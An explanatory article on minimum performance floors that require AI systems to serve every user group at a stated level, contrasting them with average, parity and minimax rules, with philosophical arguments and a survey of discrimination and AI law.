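# Minimum performance floors for the worst-served users of AI systems

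## What a performance floor is and how it differs from average and parity rules

A performance floor requires an AI system to reach a stated level of performance for every group of people who use it. If the result for any group falls below that level, the system fails, however well it works for everyone else. The groups may be speakers of different languages, patients of different ages or people with different accents. The level may be set for accuracy, missed diagnoses, transcription errors or dangerous requests that a chatbot fails to refuse.

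Most headline scores for AI systems are averages, and an average can look good while a small group gets poor service. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) built a lightweight classifier that sorts news articles in 16 African languages into seven topics. It keeps every topic whose probability clears a threshold. If exactly one topic remains, the program files the article automatically, and otherwise a person files it. The threshold was meant to keep the correct topic for 90% of articles, and it did so for 90.2% across all the languages together. The figure was only 77.5% for Somali and 83.7% for Tigrinya, while Nigerian Pidgin reached 96.4%. The system therefore meets a requirement of 90% on average, but it would fail a requirement of 90%, or even 80%, in every language.

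Something similar happens when English alone sets the standard. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) takes the confidence level that keeps a model's error rate in English at or below 5% and applies it to 51 languages. On new test items, the error rate was 0% in English but exceeded 5% in 12 of the languages and reached 11% in Albanian.

### The three rules in symbols

The system's score for group $g$ is $a_g$, and that group's share of all users is $w_g$, so the shares add up to 1.

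An average rule sets a minimum $t$ for the score over all users together:

$$\sum_g w_g a_g \ge t$$

A performance floor sets the minimum for each group separately:

$$a_g \ge t \quad \text{for every } g$$

This is the same as requiring the worst-group score, the lowest of the $a_g$, to be at least $t$. The rule does not use the shares $w_g$, so a group of a thousand people counts as much as a group of a million.

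A parity rule limits how much performance can differ between groups. For every pair of groups $g$ and $h$, it requires either a small difference, $|a_g - a_h| \le d$, or a ratio close to 1, $a_g / a_h \ge r$. It sets no minimum level of performance, so a system that performs equally badly for every group satisfies it.

Three invented systems show how far the rules can pull apart. Group A makes up 90% of users and group B the other 10%.

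| | Score for A | Score for B | Average | Worst-group score | Gap | Floor of 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 96% | 70% | 93.4% | 70% | 26 points | fails |
| System 2 | 90% | 84% | 89.4% | 84% | 6 points | passes |
| System 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | fails |

System 1 ranks first under an average rule because it gets only 66 out of a thousand requests wrong, compared with 106 for system 2 and 200 for system 3. System 3 ranks first under a parity rule, even though it serves both groups worse than system 2 does. Only system 2 meets a floor of 82% correct answers for each group.

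An average gives a small group little protection because each group's score is weighted by its share of users. Suppose an average rule requires 90%, and group B makes up 10% of users. If group A, the other 90%, scores 96%, the system still passes with a score of only 36% for group B. If group B were 1% of users, the system could get all of that group's requests wrong and still pass.

Parity rules differ in what they equalise. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* lists five common ones. Demographic parity equalises the share of each group that gets a positive decision, such as a loan. Equality of opportunity equalises that share only among people who merit a positive decision. Equalized odds also equalises it among people who do not. Predictive parity equalises how often positive decisions turn out to be right, and calibration requires that a predicted 70% chance comes true 70% of the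 time in each group. In general, a system cannot meet all of these at once. There is also no natural size for the permitted gap. Many researchers accept a difference below 0.1, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes as a research convention, not a binding legal standard. Applied to the accuracies in the table, that allowance would pass systems 2 and 3.

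In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) propose the floor, which they call a "minimum rate constraint", as an alternative to parity because a developer can reach parity by levelling down, or making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. Levelling down doesn't help a developer meet a floor.

### Floors and minimax

A floor and minimax both use the worst-group score, but a floor only checks whether a single system passes. Minimax compares several systems and picks the one with the lowest worst-group error. This is the system $s$ that minimizes $\max_g e_g(s)$, where $e_g(s)$ is the error of system $s$ for group $g$. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) proposed minimax as a standard for classifiers in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*.

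In the table, the worst-group errors are 30%, 16% and 20%, so minimax picks system 2, which is also the only system that passes the floor. The two rules agree here only because of these particular numbers. If system 2 were unavailable, minimax would pick system 3, even though its worst-group accuracy of 80% fails the floor. If the floor were lowered to 70%, all three systems would pass, and the buyer would have to choose among them on some other basis.

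*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) treats minimax and floors as separate mathematical problems and shows how they connect. The first problem is plain minimax. The second is to find the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error at or below a ceiling $\gamma$, which is equivalent to a floor on performance. This second problem has a solution only if $\gamma$ is no lower than the minimax error, so minimax also gives the strictest floor that any available model can meet. For example, none of the three systems above meets a floor of 85%.

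Minimax and parity rules can also lead to different results on real data. Diana and colleagues trained models on arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The minimax model had an error of about 32.5% for its worst-served group and as little as 29.5% for others. The model with equalised errors had an error of 38% to 39% for every group, so every group was worse off. These errors were measured on the training data and might differ somewhat on new cases.

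Martinez and colleagues show that, with only two groups, minimax and the smallest-gap rule choose the same system if we first discard every system that another beats for one group without doing worse for the other. This test removes system 3, and system 2 has the smallest gap among those left. With three or more groups, the two rules can disagree, because a change may narrow the gap between the best- and worst-served groups while raising the error of both, and the resulting system may still pass the test if a third group gains.

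Minimax can also produce ties when there are more groups. A system that scores 84%, 85% and 97% across three groups ties with one that scores 84%, 90% and 93%, because the worst score is 84% in both cases. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst group, and then the next, which would favour the second system. A floor does not break the tie, so both systems pass or both fail.

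### Accuracy ratios and error ratios

Suppose a system is right 96% of the time for one group and 90% of the time for another. The ratio of the accuracies is 0.94, which sounds close to equal, but the second group's error rate is 10%, 2.5 times the first group's 4%. The same system could therefore pass or fail a parity rule that sets a ratio without specifying whether it applies to accuracy or error rates.

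Epidemiologists have long known this problem because they must choose whether to count deaths or survivors. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) compares people with Covid-19 in Italy and Mexico in June 2020. Among patients in their forties, 0.9% died in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico. Among patients in their sixties, 10.6% died in Italy and 25.3% in Mexico. Measured by the ratio of death rates, Mexico's disadvantage was much larger for the younger patients (8.3 times against 2.4), but measured by the ratio of survival rates, it was larger for the older ones. The difference in percentage points is the same size whether one counts deaths or survivors, and it was larger for the older patients (14.7 points against 6.6).

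The two ratios can also move in opposite directions as a system gets better. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes how, as survival from a disease improves generally, relative differences in survival tend to shrink while relative differences in mortality tend to grow. Similarly, if the accuracy rates of the system above improve from 96% and 90% to 99% and 97%, the accuracy ratio rises from 0.94 to 0.98, apparently a step towards equality, but the error ratio worsens from 2.5 to 3.

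Developers do publish ratios of this kind. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score on a knowledge test in 14 other languages as a percentage of its English score. For Yoruba, the figure is 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Readers cannot work out how often either model is wrong in Yoruba without its English score. The same 87.0% is consistent with very different error rates. If Haiku scored 90% in English, it would score 78.3% in Yoruba, and its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%. If it scored 70% in English, its error rate would rise by less than a third, from 30% to 39.1%.

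A floor avoids this ambiguity because "at least 90% right" and "at most 10% wrong" are the same requirement. But checking a floor requires absolute scores, which a table of ratios does not provide.

### What a complete floor has to specify

The requirement that a system "must work well for everyone" becomes a performance floor only when someone specifies the measure, the groups, the threshold, the test and the consequence of failing.

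Setting a performance floor starts with choosing a measure, because a threshold alone doesn't specify what must lie above it, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out. Accuracy is often a poor choice. If fewer than 1% of people have cancer, a program that never reports it is more than 99% accurate. Recall, the share of real cases that the program finds, is a better measure in this case.

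Then come the groups. Scores by language say nothing about dialects within a language, and a floor protects only the groups on its list.

The threshold may come from a judgement about tolerable harm, from what competing products achieve, or occasionally from a mathematical result. *OxEnsemble* (2025) sets a minimum recall for every group in a system that combines several models. It proves that, if the models make their mistakes independently, any minimum above 50% is enough for the combination to be competent on a group, in the technical sense the method requires.

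A performance floor must specify which data to test on and how to handle sampling error. To fix their news classifier, Vangala and Navya gave each language its own threshold, and every language then scored between 89.1% and 91.0%. Read literally, a floor of 90% would fail the language at 89.1%. A rule that allows for sampling error might pass it, while a rule that requires the lower confidence bound (the lowest true score still compatible with the results) to reach 90% might fail even the language at 91.0%. The origin of the data can matter more than the choice between these rules. When the same researchers set thresholds for classifying tweets on one official batch of data and tested them on another, Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%. After they shuffled the two batches together, it scored 90%.

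The last part of a floor is a consequence for missing it. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide that accompanies a software library, recommends reporting the worst group's performance wherever the aim is to guarantee a minimum quality of service. Its example is speech recognition, where word error rates can differ greatly between groups of speakers. Reporting is useful, but a reported number is a floor only if someone has to act on it. The consequence might be a refused licence, a lost contract or a service withdrawn in one language. In the news classifier, the consequence is more human labour, since keeping the promise in Somali requires people to handle 42.9% of the articles, up from 9.5%.

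### Safety as something to score

A floor with these five parts can apply to measures other than accuracy. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an attempt to get such help anyway, by wording or disguising the request so that it gets past the model's training or filters. Over-refusal is when the model turns down a harmless request. Testers can count refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks and over-refusals. The harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with, is also an error rate, and it can differ between languages.

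A safety floor needs to be paired with a limit on over-refusal. Diana and colleagues remark that a classifier can bring its false positives to zero in every group by always answering no. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero in every language, but it is useless.

China already sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025. It requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement against the state to breaches of privacy. An appendix, offered for reference, adds pass marks for refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer,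 on a random sample of at least 300 questions of each kind.

That supplies a measure, a threshold, a test and a consequence, since a service that misses the pass marks is non-compliant, but it doesn't specify groups that must each meet the threshold. The question banks must cover every language the service supports, but the pass marks apply to the whole sample, so this is in effect an average rule in which each language is weighted by its share of the questions. Suppose a sample contains 300 questions that the model should refuse, 270 in Chinese and 30 in another language. A model that refuses 268 of the Chinese questions and only 18 of the others has refused 95.3% and passes, although it answered two in five of the harmful questions in the other language.

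## Arguments for and against protecting the worst-served group

The main strength of an average rule is that it gives every user the same weight. Someone who speaks a common language has as strong a claim to a right answer as someone who speaks a rare one. A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by their total benefit, will therefore choose whichever system gives the most right answers overall. Minimax can require a different choice. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time for 990,000 users and 80% of the time for another 10,000, while a rival is right 82% of the time for the large group and 81% for the small one. Minimax requires choosing the rival. If every user asks one question, the rival gives right answers to 100 more people in the small group and 128,700 fewer in the large group.

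A performance floor requires this sacrifice only at some thresholds. Both systems meet a floor of 80%, so a buyer can keep the first system, but a floor of 81% would rule it out.

There is also a position between counting all gains equally and looking only at the worst-off. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls it the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians often help badly-off people too, because such people are likely to be easier to help. On the Priority View, helping them has extra weight even when they are harder to help. Applied to group scores, the view amounts to choosing the system with the highest value of

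$$\sum_g w_g f(a_g)$$

where $f$ rises more and more slowly as the score $a_g$ goes up. If $f$ is a straight line, this is just the average.

A small example in Parfit's lecture separates the three views. Two people can be at levels 20 and 10, or at 25 and 9. The second outcome has the larger total (34 against 30), while the first is better for the worse-off person. The Priority View favours the second outcome if $f$ is the square root, but narrowly favours the first if $f(x) = -1/x$. Parfit leaves the amount of extra weight given to the worse off to judgement.

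### Competitive and absolute goods

Parity makes most sense where people compete. Suppose an employer can interview 40 people and has 100 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups. A floor of 15% on each group's interview rate would allow 25 interviews for one group and 15 for the other, while parity would require 20 for each. Moving five interviews from the first group to the second isn't levelling down, because five people in the second group get them. Higher scores on the employer's test wouldn't help the second group if the first group's scores rose just as much.

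Discrimination is comparative in the same sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that showing discrimination requires showing that someone is worse off than someone else, which is why the four-fifths rule in US employment practice compares groups' selection rates. But Parfit points out that comparative justice has a limit, because if we treat everyone equally unjustly, nobody has a comparative complaint.

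When an AI program misreads a patient's cancer scan, misreading everyone else's scans as well would not make her better off. Parfit's analogy is that people who find it hard to breathe at high altitude would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe accuracy in cancer screening as non-rivalrous, meaning that greater accuracy for one group doesn't leave less for others. The case for a floor is strongest here, because what matters to the patient is how often the program misses cancers in people like her.

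The same program can raise both kinds of question. If a hospital can follow up only 500 of the patients it flags, a place among those 500 is a competitive good, but an accurate reading of a patient's scan is not.

John Rawls's difference principle, set out in *A Theory of Justice*, permits social and economic inequalities only if they make the least advantaged group as well off as possible. This is a form of maximin, the rule of choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. Minimax is the same rule applied to errors instead of benefits. Rawls ranked the difference principle below fair equality of opportunity, which governs access to jobs and offices. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* adds that Rawls illustrated the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes, while most later philosophers wrote about individuals. AI tests that report scores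 by group are closer to Rawls's version.

### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would remove an inequality without helping any blind person, and many people cannot believe that this would be better in any way. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Some egalitarians accept the conclusion. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters."

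Parfit (2012) later argued that this reply is not enough, because a moral theory may reach sensible verdicts overall and still be wrong about what counts as an improvement. Egalitarians could more safely hold that inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, and that we have reason to remove it only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. This view avoids the objection, but it does not support a rule based only on the size of a gap.

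Jackson, Mississippi, levelled down when a court ordered it to desegregate its public swimming pools. The city closed them all, which deprived white residents of pools without benefiting Black residents, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this with a more sympathetic case, in which Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples. They accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified as a protest or as a way to remove an entrenched privilege. They doubt that this defence applies to fairness software, which adjusts decisions to satisfy a formula without any such plan.

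The paper's main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers first change some of the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which eventually become too many to accept. The developers can then close the remaining gap by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". Recall is then equal for both groups, but only because the program misses more cancers in white patients.

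Fairness software can make the better-served group worse off because a parity rule doesn't specify the level that groups must share. A program can satisfy demographic parity by approving everyone, no one, or the same share of each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate option, and the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain decisions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Their results alone couldn't show whether the better-served group had to lose for the other to gain. Fairness reports often give only the gap, so readers can't tell whether anyone gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite computer vision research by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods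 narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

### Why minimax is never worse than equal errors

Diana and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer minimax to equal errors: a minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model that equalises errors. The proof is short. Take any model $p$ that has the same error, $c$, for every group. Its worst-group error is also $c$. The minimax model $m$ has the lowest worst-group error of all the available models, so its own worst-group error is at most $c$. Every other group's error under $m$ is no higher than that. For each group $k$, then,

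$$e_k(m) \;\le\; \max_g e_g(m) \;\le\; \max_g e_g(p) \;=\; c \;=\; e_k(p).$$

The minimax model is the one with the lowest error rate for its worst-served group. If any group does strictly better under this model than under the best equal-error model, the equal-error model achieves equality only by making extra mistakes for that group. A developer could build the best equal-error model by finding the minimax model and then adding mistakes for every group that does better than the worst-served one.

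The argument holds only if both models come from the same class. Suppose one model has an error of 10% for group A and 30% for group B, and another has the reverse. A developer who tosses a coin to choose the model for each case gets an error of 20% for both groups. If minimax were limited to the two fixed models, its worst-group error would be 30%, higher than the 20% from the coin toss. Diana and colleagues avoid this problem by applying minimax to random mixtures of models as well.

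It also requires exactly equal errors. If a parity rule allows a gap of up to $d$, a group can have a higher error under minimax than under the parity model, but by no more than $d$. This is because the minimax model's worst error is at most the parity model's worst error, which is at most $d$ above the parity model's error for any other group.

More important, the theorem applies to error rates, not selection rates. A hiring program that selects equal shares of two groups might have error rates of 10% for one and 20% for the other. The minimax program might have an error rate of 18% for both, which is worse for the first group. The theorem therefore doesn't weaken the case for equal selection rates in the competitive settings where they are most attractive.

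Finally, the inequality holds for the errors the developer minimises, which are normally errors on a training sample. Diana and colleagues show that the smaller a group's sample, the more its error in the sample can differ from its error in the wider population. The result is therefore least certain for the smallest group, which is often the one a floor should protect.

Minimax selects the model with the lowest error rate for the worst-served group, which gives the strictest floor that any available model can meet. If that model fails a floor on accuracy, every equal-error model in the same class fails it too. But a model that passes a floor can still be worse for some groups than an equal-error model. With a 20% ceiling on errors, a model with error rates of 20% for one group and 5% for another passes, although the first group would be better off with a model whose error rate was 15% for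 both.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate constraint, which can apply to recall, precision or the share of positive decisions. They tested it on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of census records. An ordinary classifier gave women positive decisions much less often than men. Enforcing demographic parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. When they instead imposed a minimum and raised it, only the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. Reaching parity this way reduced accuracy more than enforcing it directly. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as enforcing parity did, without reducing accuracy or the men's rate.

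How much this proves depends on whether a positive decision is a benefit. Approving everyone for a loan satisfies any minimum approval rate, but it means lending to people who cannot repay. A minimum recall has the same weakness, because a program that flags every patient finds every cancer. A minimum rate, like a safety floor, therefore needs a limit on the opposite mistake, which here is wrongly approving or flagging people.

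A minimum performance floor can still leave a group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow performance to fall for one group where this is necessary to improve it for another. In the three-system example, moving from system 1 to system 2 lowers group A's performance by six points and raises group B's by fourteen. A supporter of averages will ask whether the gain justifies the loss, but a floor of 82% settles the choice regardless of the size of either group.

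Some threshold rules permit levelling down, where a developer complies by making people worse off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* considers a rule under which the same share of each group must have enough of some benefit. If 90% of one group and 70% of another have enough, a developer could comply by cutting both shares to 60%. The rule allows this because it requires parity between the groups' shares but sets no minimum for them. The paper describes a minimum share for each group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, as a way to avoid the problem.

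The same paper exposes a weakness in floors on group averages. Suppose people need a score of 50 to get by, and the floor requires each group to average at least 50. If 95% of a group score 51 and the rest score 10, the average is just under 49 and the group fails. If 95% score 49 and the rest score 90, the average is just over 51 and the group passes, even though only 5% of its members reach 50. A floor on the share of people who reach 50 gets both cases right. This matters whenever a test averages over people with very different results, as speakers of the same dialect may have with a transcription program.

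### Is the threshold arbitrary?

The philosophical view closest to a performance floor is sufficientarianism, which Harry Frankfurt set out in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Frankfurt holds, as quoted in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether one had more than others." His case is easiest to accept when "enough" has a clear meaning. For example, if ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only forty units, all ten would die if the food were divided equally, but eight would live if they each got five units.

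Accuracy seldom has a point at which outcomes for users change sharply. A chatbot that improves from 89.9% to 90.1% goes from failing a 90% floor to passing it, but little changes for its users. *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* argues that there is a level of well-being with special moral importance, but that level applies to a person's life as a whole and does not translate into a pass mark for a classifier, so someone has to choose the pass mark.

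The need to choose a number is a real objection to floors, but it applies to other rules too. Parity rules need a permitted gap, and the Priority View needs a weighting. Choosing the system with the best average or the best worst-group score requires no such number, but a regulator can't use that method to judge whether the best system on offer is good enough to use. Mittelstadt and colleagues see the need to argue about how much harm is acceptable as an advantage, because parity formulas let developers skip that argument.

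A harder problem is that sometimes not everyone can reach the threshold, as in Frankfurt's food example. If the floor is 80%, a pass-or-fail rule treats a system whose worst-served group scores 79% the same as one whose worst-served group scores 40%. Counting how many groups pass would be worse, because a developer would get credit for raising one group from 79% to 80% but none for raising another from 40% to 79%. Testers should publish failing groups' scores along with the pass-or-fail result.

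### Gaps above the threshold

Paula Casal's article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims within Frankfurt's view. The positive thesis is that it matters for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further requirements, such as equality or priority for the worse off, don't matter, at least once everyone is above it. According to *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Casal objects that the positive thesis doesn't establish the negative one, because even when everyone has enough, it may matter how unequally the rest is shared. An 80% floor is met whether two groups score 81% and 99% or 98% and 99%.

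According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority without replacing them. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012) offers a milder version of the sufficiency view, in which our reasons to benefit people change in kind once they have enough but do not disappear. Either position suits a performance floor, because systems can be required to meet the floor first, and another rule can then be used to choose among those that pass. For a hiring tool, the second rule might be equal selection rates across groups. For a diagnostic tool, it might be the lowest overall error, or extra weight for the groups closest to the threshold.

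Neglecting the second-worst group is mainly a problem for minimax, since a floor requires performance for every group to meet the threshold. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* addresses this by choosing, among the models that minimize the worst group's error, those that minimize the second-worst group's error, and so on.

This sounds like a natural improvement, but tiny measurement errors can upset it. The paper's example has three groups and two models, which a developer may mix at random. With the paper's small margin set at half a percentage point, the errors are:

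| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 51% | 0% | 50% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 50.5% | 25% | 25% |

Only model 1 achieves the lowest possible worst-group error, 50%, so the exact rule selects it. If the developer slightly misjudges that minimum and accepts a worst-group error of up to 50.5%, the mixture also qualifies, and the rule selects it instead because it halves the second-worst error. A half-point mistake about group 1 raises group 3's error from zero to 25%. The researchers therefore build a more careful tolerance into their definition, and they prove that a model that meets the definition on a large enough sample from every group will approximately meet it in the wider population. A buyer who ranks systems strictly by their second- and third-worst scores isn't protected against small errors of this kind.

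### Groups whose data are noisier

A common floor is hardest to defend when some groups are harder to make predictions about. The lowest error any model could reach on a given set of inputs, called the Bayes error, is rarely the same across groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* points out that this is why equalising errors generally means adding mistakes for someone. If the best achievable accuracy is 97% for one group and 78% for another, no model can meet a floor of 90% for both. A floor of 78% is achievable, but it would let the first group's accuracy fall 19 points below what is possible.

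Setting a separate threshold for each group would solve the technical problem by officially accepting worse service for one of them. This is a poor solution if the floor exists because missed diagnoses harm patients, since the harm is the same whether the cause is careless training or noisy data. It would be more consistent to conclude that the program is not good enough for that group.

Sometimes the noise comes from the equipment. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in darker-skinned patients during the Covid-19 pandemic and delayed their treatment. Retraining a model cannot recover information that a sensor never recorded, but a better sensor can record it. In other cases, developers can collect more informative data about patients, or a health service can pay for more screening.

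Those remedies cost money, so the argument for averages applies again. There may always be one more rare condition or small group below the floor, and if spending had no limit, each would take priority over any improvement for everyone else. Sufficientarians who give no weight to benefits above the threshold have to accept that result. Someone who holds the Priority View can stop spending when the next improvement for the worst-served group is too small to justify what others give up for it.

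## What discrimination and AI law require

Discrimination law mostly compares groups with each other, and AI law mostly requires developers to document and disclose. The main US test for hiring, the four-fifths rule, is a parity rule based on the ratio of groups' selection rates. New York City makes employers publish the same ratio but doesn't set a minimum. Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, and the European Union requires "appropriate" accuracy without specifying a number. None of these is a performance floor. The closest thing to one is a fixed limit on face recognition errors.

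### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another, an effect lawyers call disparate impact or adverse impact. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, although neither had much to do with doing the job well.

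Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a numerical test for it in 1978. Under the guidelines, in the edition published by the EEOC (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If $s_g$ is the share of applicants from group $g$ who are hired, the rule flags group $g$ when

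$$\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h} < 0.8$$

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives this example:

| Group | Hiring rate | Ratio to highest rate | Adverse impact indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 100% | no |
| Black | 51% | 85% | no |
| Hispanic | 48% | 80% | no |
| American Indian | 45% | 75% | yes |

The agencies call the ratio a "rule of thumb" for finding serious discrepancies, and a flagged employer has not necessarily broken the law. Under Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, the employer can defend a hiring practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

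The rule does not set a minimum level of accuracy. Halving every hiring rate in the table would leave the ratios unchanged. With enough applicants, an employer who hired by lottery would easily pass, even though a lottery does not measure who can do the job. The guidelines require evidence of validity, such as data showing that test scores predict important parts of job performance, only when a group's rate falls short.

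The result also depends on whether one compares acceptance or rejection rates, just as comparing accuracy can give a different result from comparing error rates. Suppose a ban on applicants with arrest records would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The acceptance rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 94%, which passes. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. The EEOC gives this as an example in which the agencies would find adverse impact despite the passing ratio, because the national figures are statistically reliable and the difference matters in practice.

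### Small numbers

Chance can easily push a small group's ratio below four-fifths. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio is 75%, below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies say they would not assume adverse impact from such numbers without other evidence.

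Suppose each of the 20 Black applicants has a 20% chance of being hired, and the white hiring rate is exactly 20%. The employer would still, by chance, hire three or fewer of the Black applicants, and so fail the test, about 41% of the time. With 200 Black applicants, it would fail about 6% of the time. The test also misses real differences. If Black applicants had only a 12% chance, against 20% for white applicants, an employer with 20 Black applicants would still hire four or more of them, and pass, about 21% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* also concludes that the rule overlooks many cases of discrimination and often flags employers who treat everyone alike.

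Significance tests would reduce the false alarms, but the agencies chose not to rely mainly on them because they often miss even large real differences in small samples. The agencies prefer to look at more data, from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere.

The calculation leaves out some groups. The guidelines ask for yearly findings only for groups that make up at least 2% of the relevant workforce or, for hiring, more than 2% of applicants. Employers must compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but they need not compare Black women with white men. The agencies reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. That assumption is weak for an AI system. If a system scored 90% for Black men and white women but 70% for Black women and white men, and the four subgroups were the same size,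 the averages by race and by sex would all be 80%.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, applies this calculation to automated hiring and promotion tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, and also for each combination of them, which the federal guidelines do not require.

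Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median for all applicants. If 60% of men and 40% of women do, the women's impact ratio is 0.67. About half of all applicants score above the median whatever the tool measures, so the ratio doesn't measure whether the scores predict good work.

An employer complies with Local Law 144 by publishing its ratio, whether that ratio is 0.67 or 0.98. The law therefore requires employers to report a measure of parity but not to reach any particular level of it, although a rejected applicant might cite a low ratio in a lawsuit under other laws. The penalties are for failing to follow the law's procedures. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts them at up to $1,500 per violation per day. A state comptroller's audit in December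 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The EEOC's guidance document *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how disparate-impact law applied to AI hiring software. The federal government has since largely stopped enforcing that law. President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC planned to close nearly all pending complaints that rested only on unintentional discrimination, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers who filed them would receive letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own.

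The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while a worker has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

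The central argument is that if unequal hiring rates can bring a lawsuit, employers may start making decisions by race to keep the rates close. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department feared such a lawsuit after white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that doing so was illegal discrimination. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it published its AI guidance, defends the older approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the question to ask of any screening tool is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

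A floor on accuracy would avoid part of the Justice Department's objection, since it doesn't require employers to hire groups at similar rates. It would also answer Burrows's question more directly than a selection ratio does. But an employer would need a better test to meet it, because Title VII has forbidden employers since 1991 to use a different cut-off score for each race on employment tests.

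Other agencies have followed. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the EEOC expected the withdrawal would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

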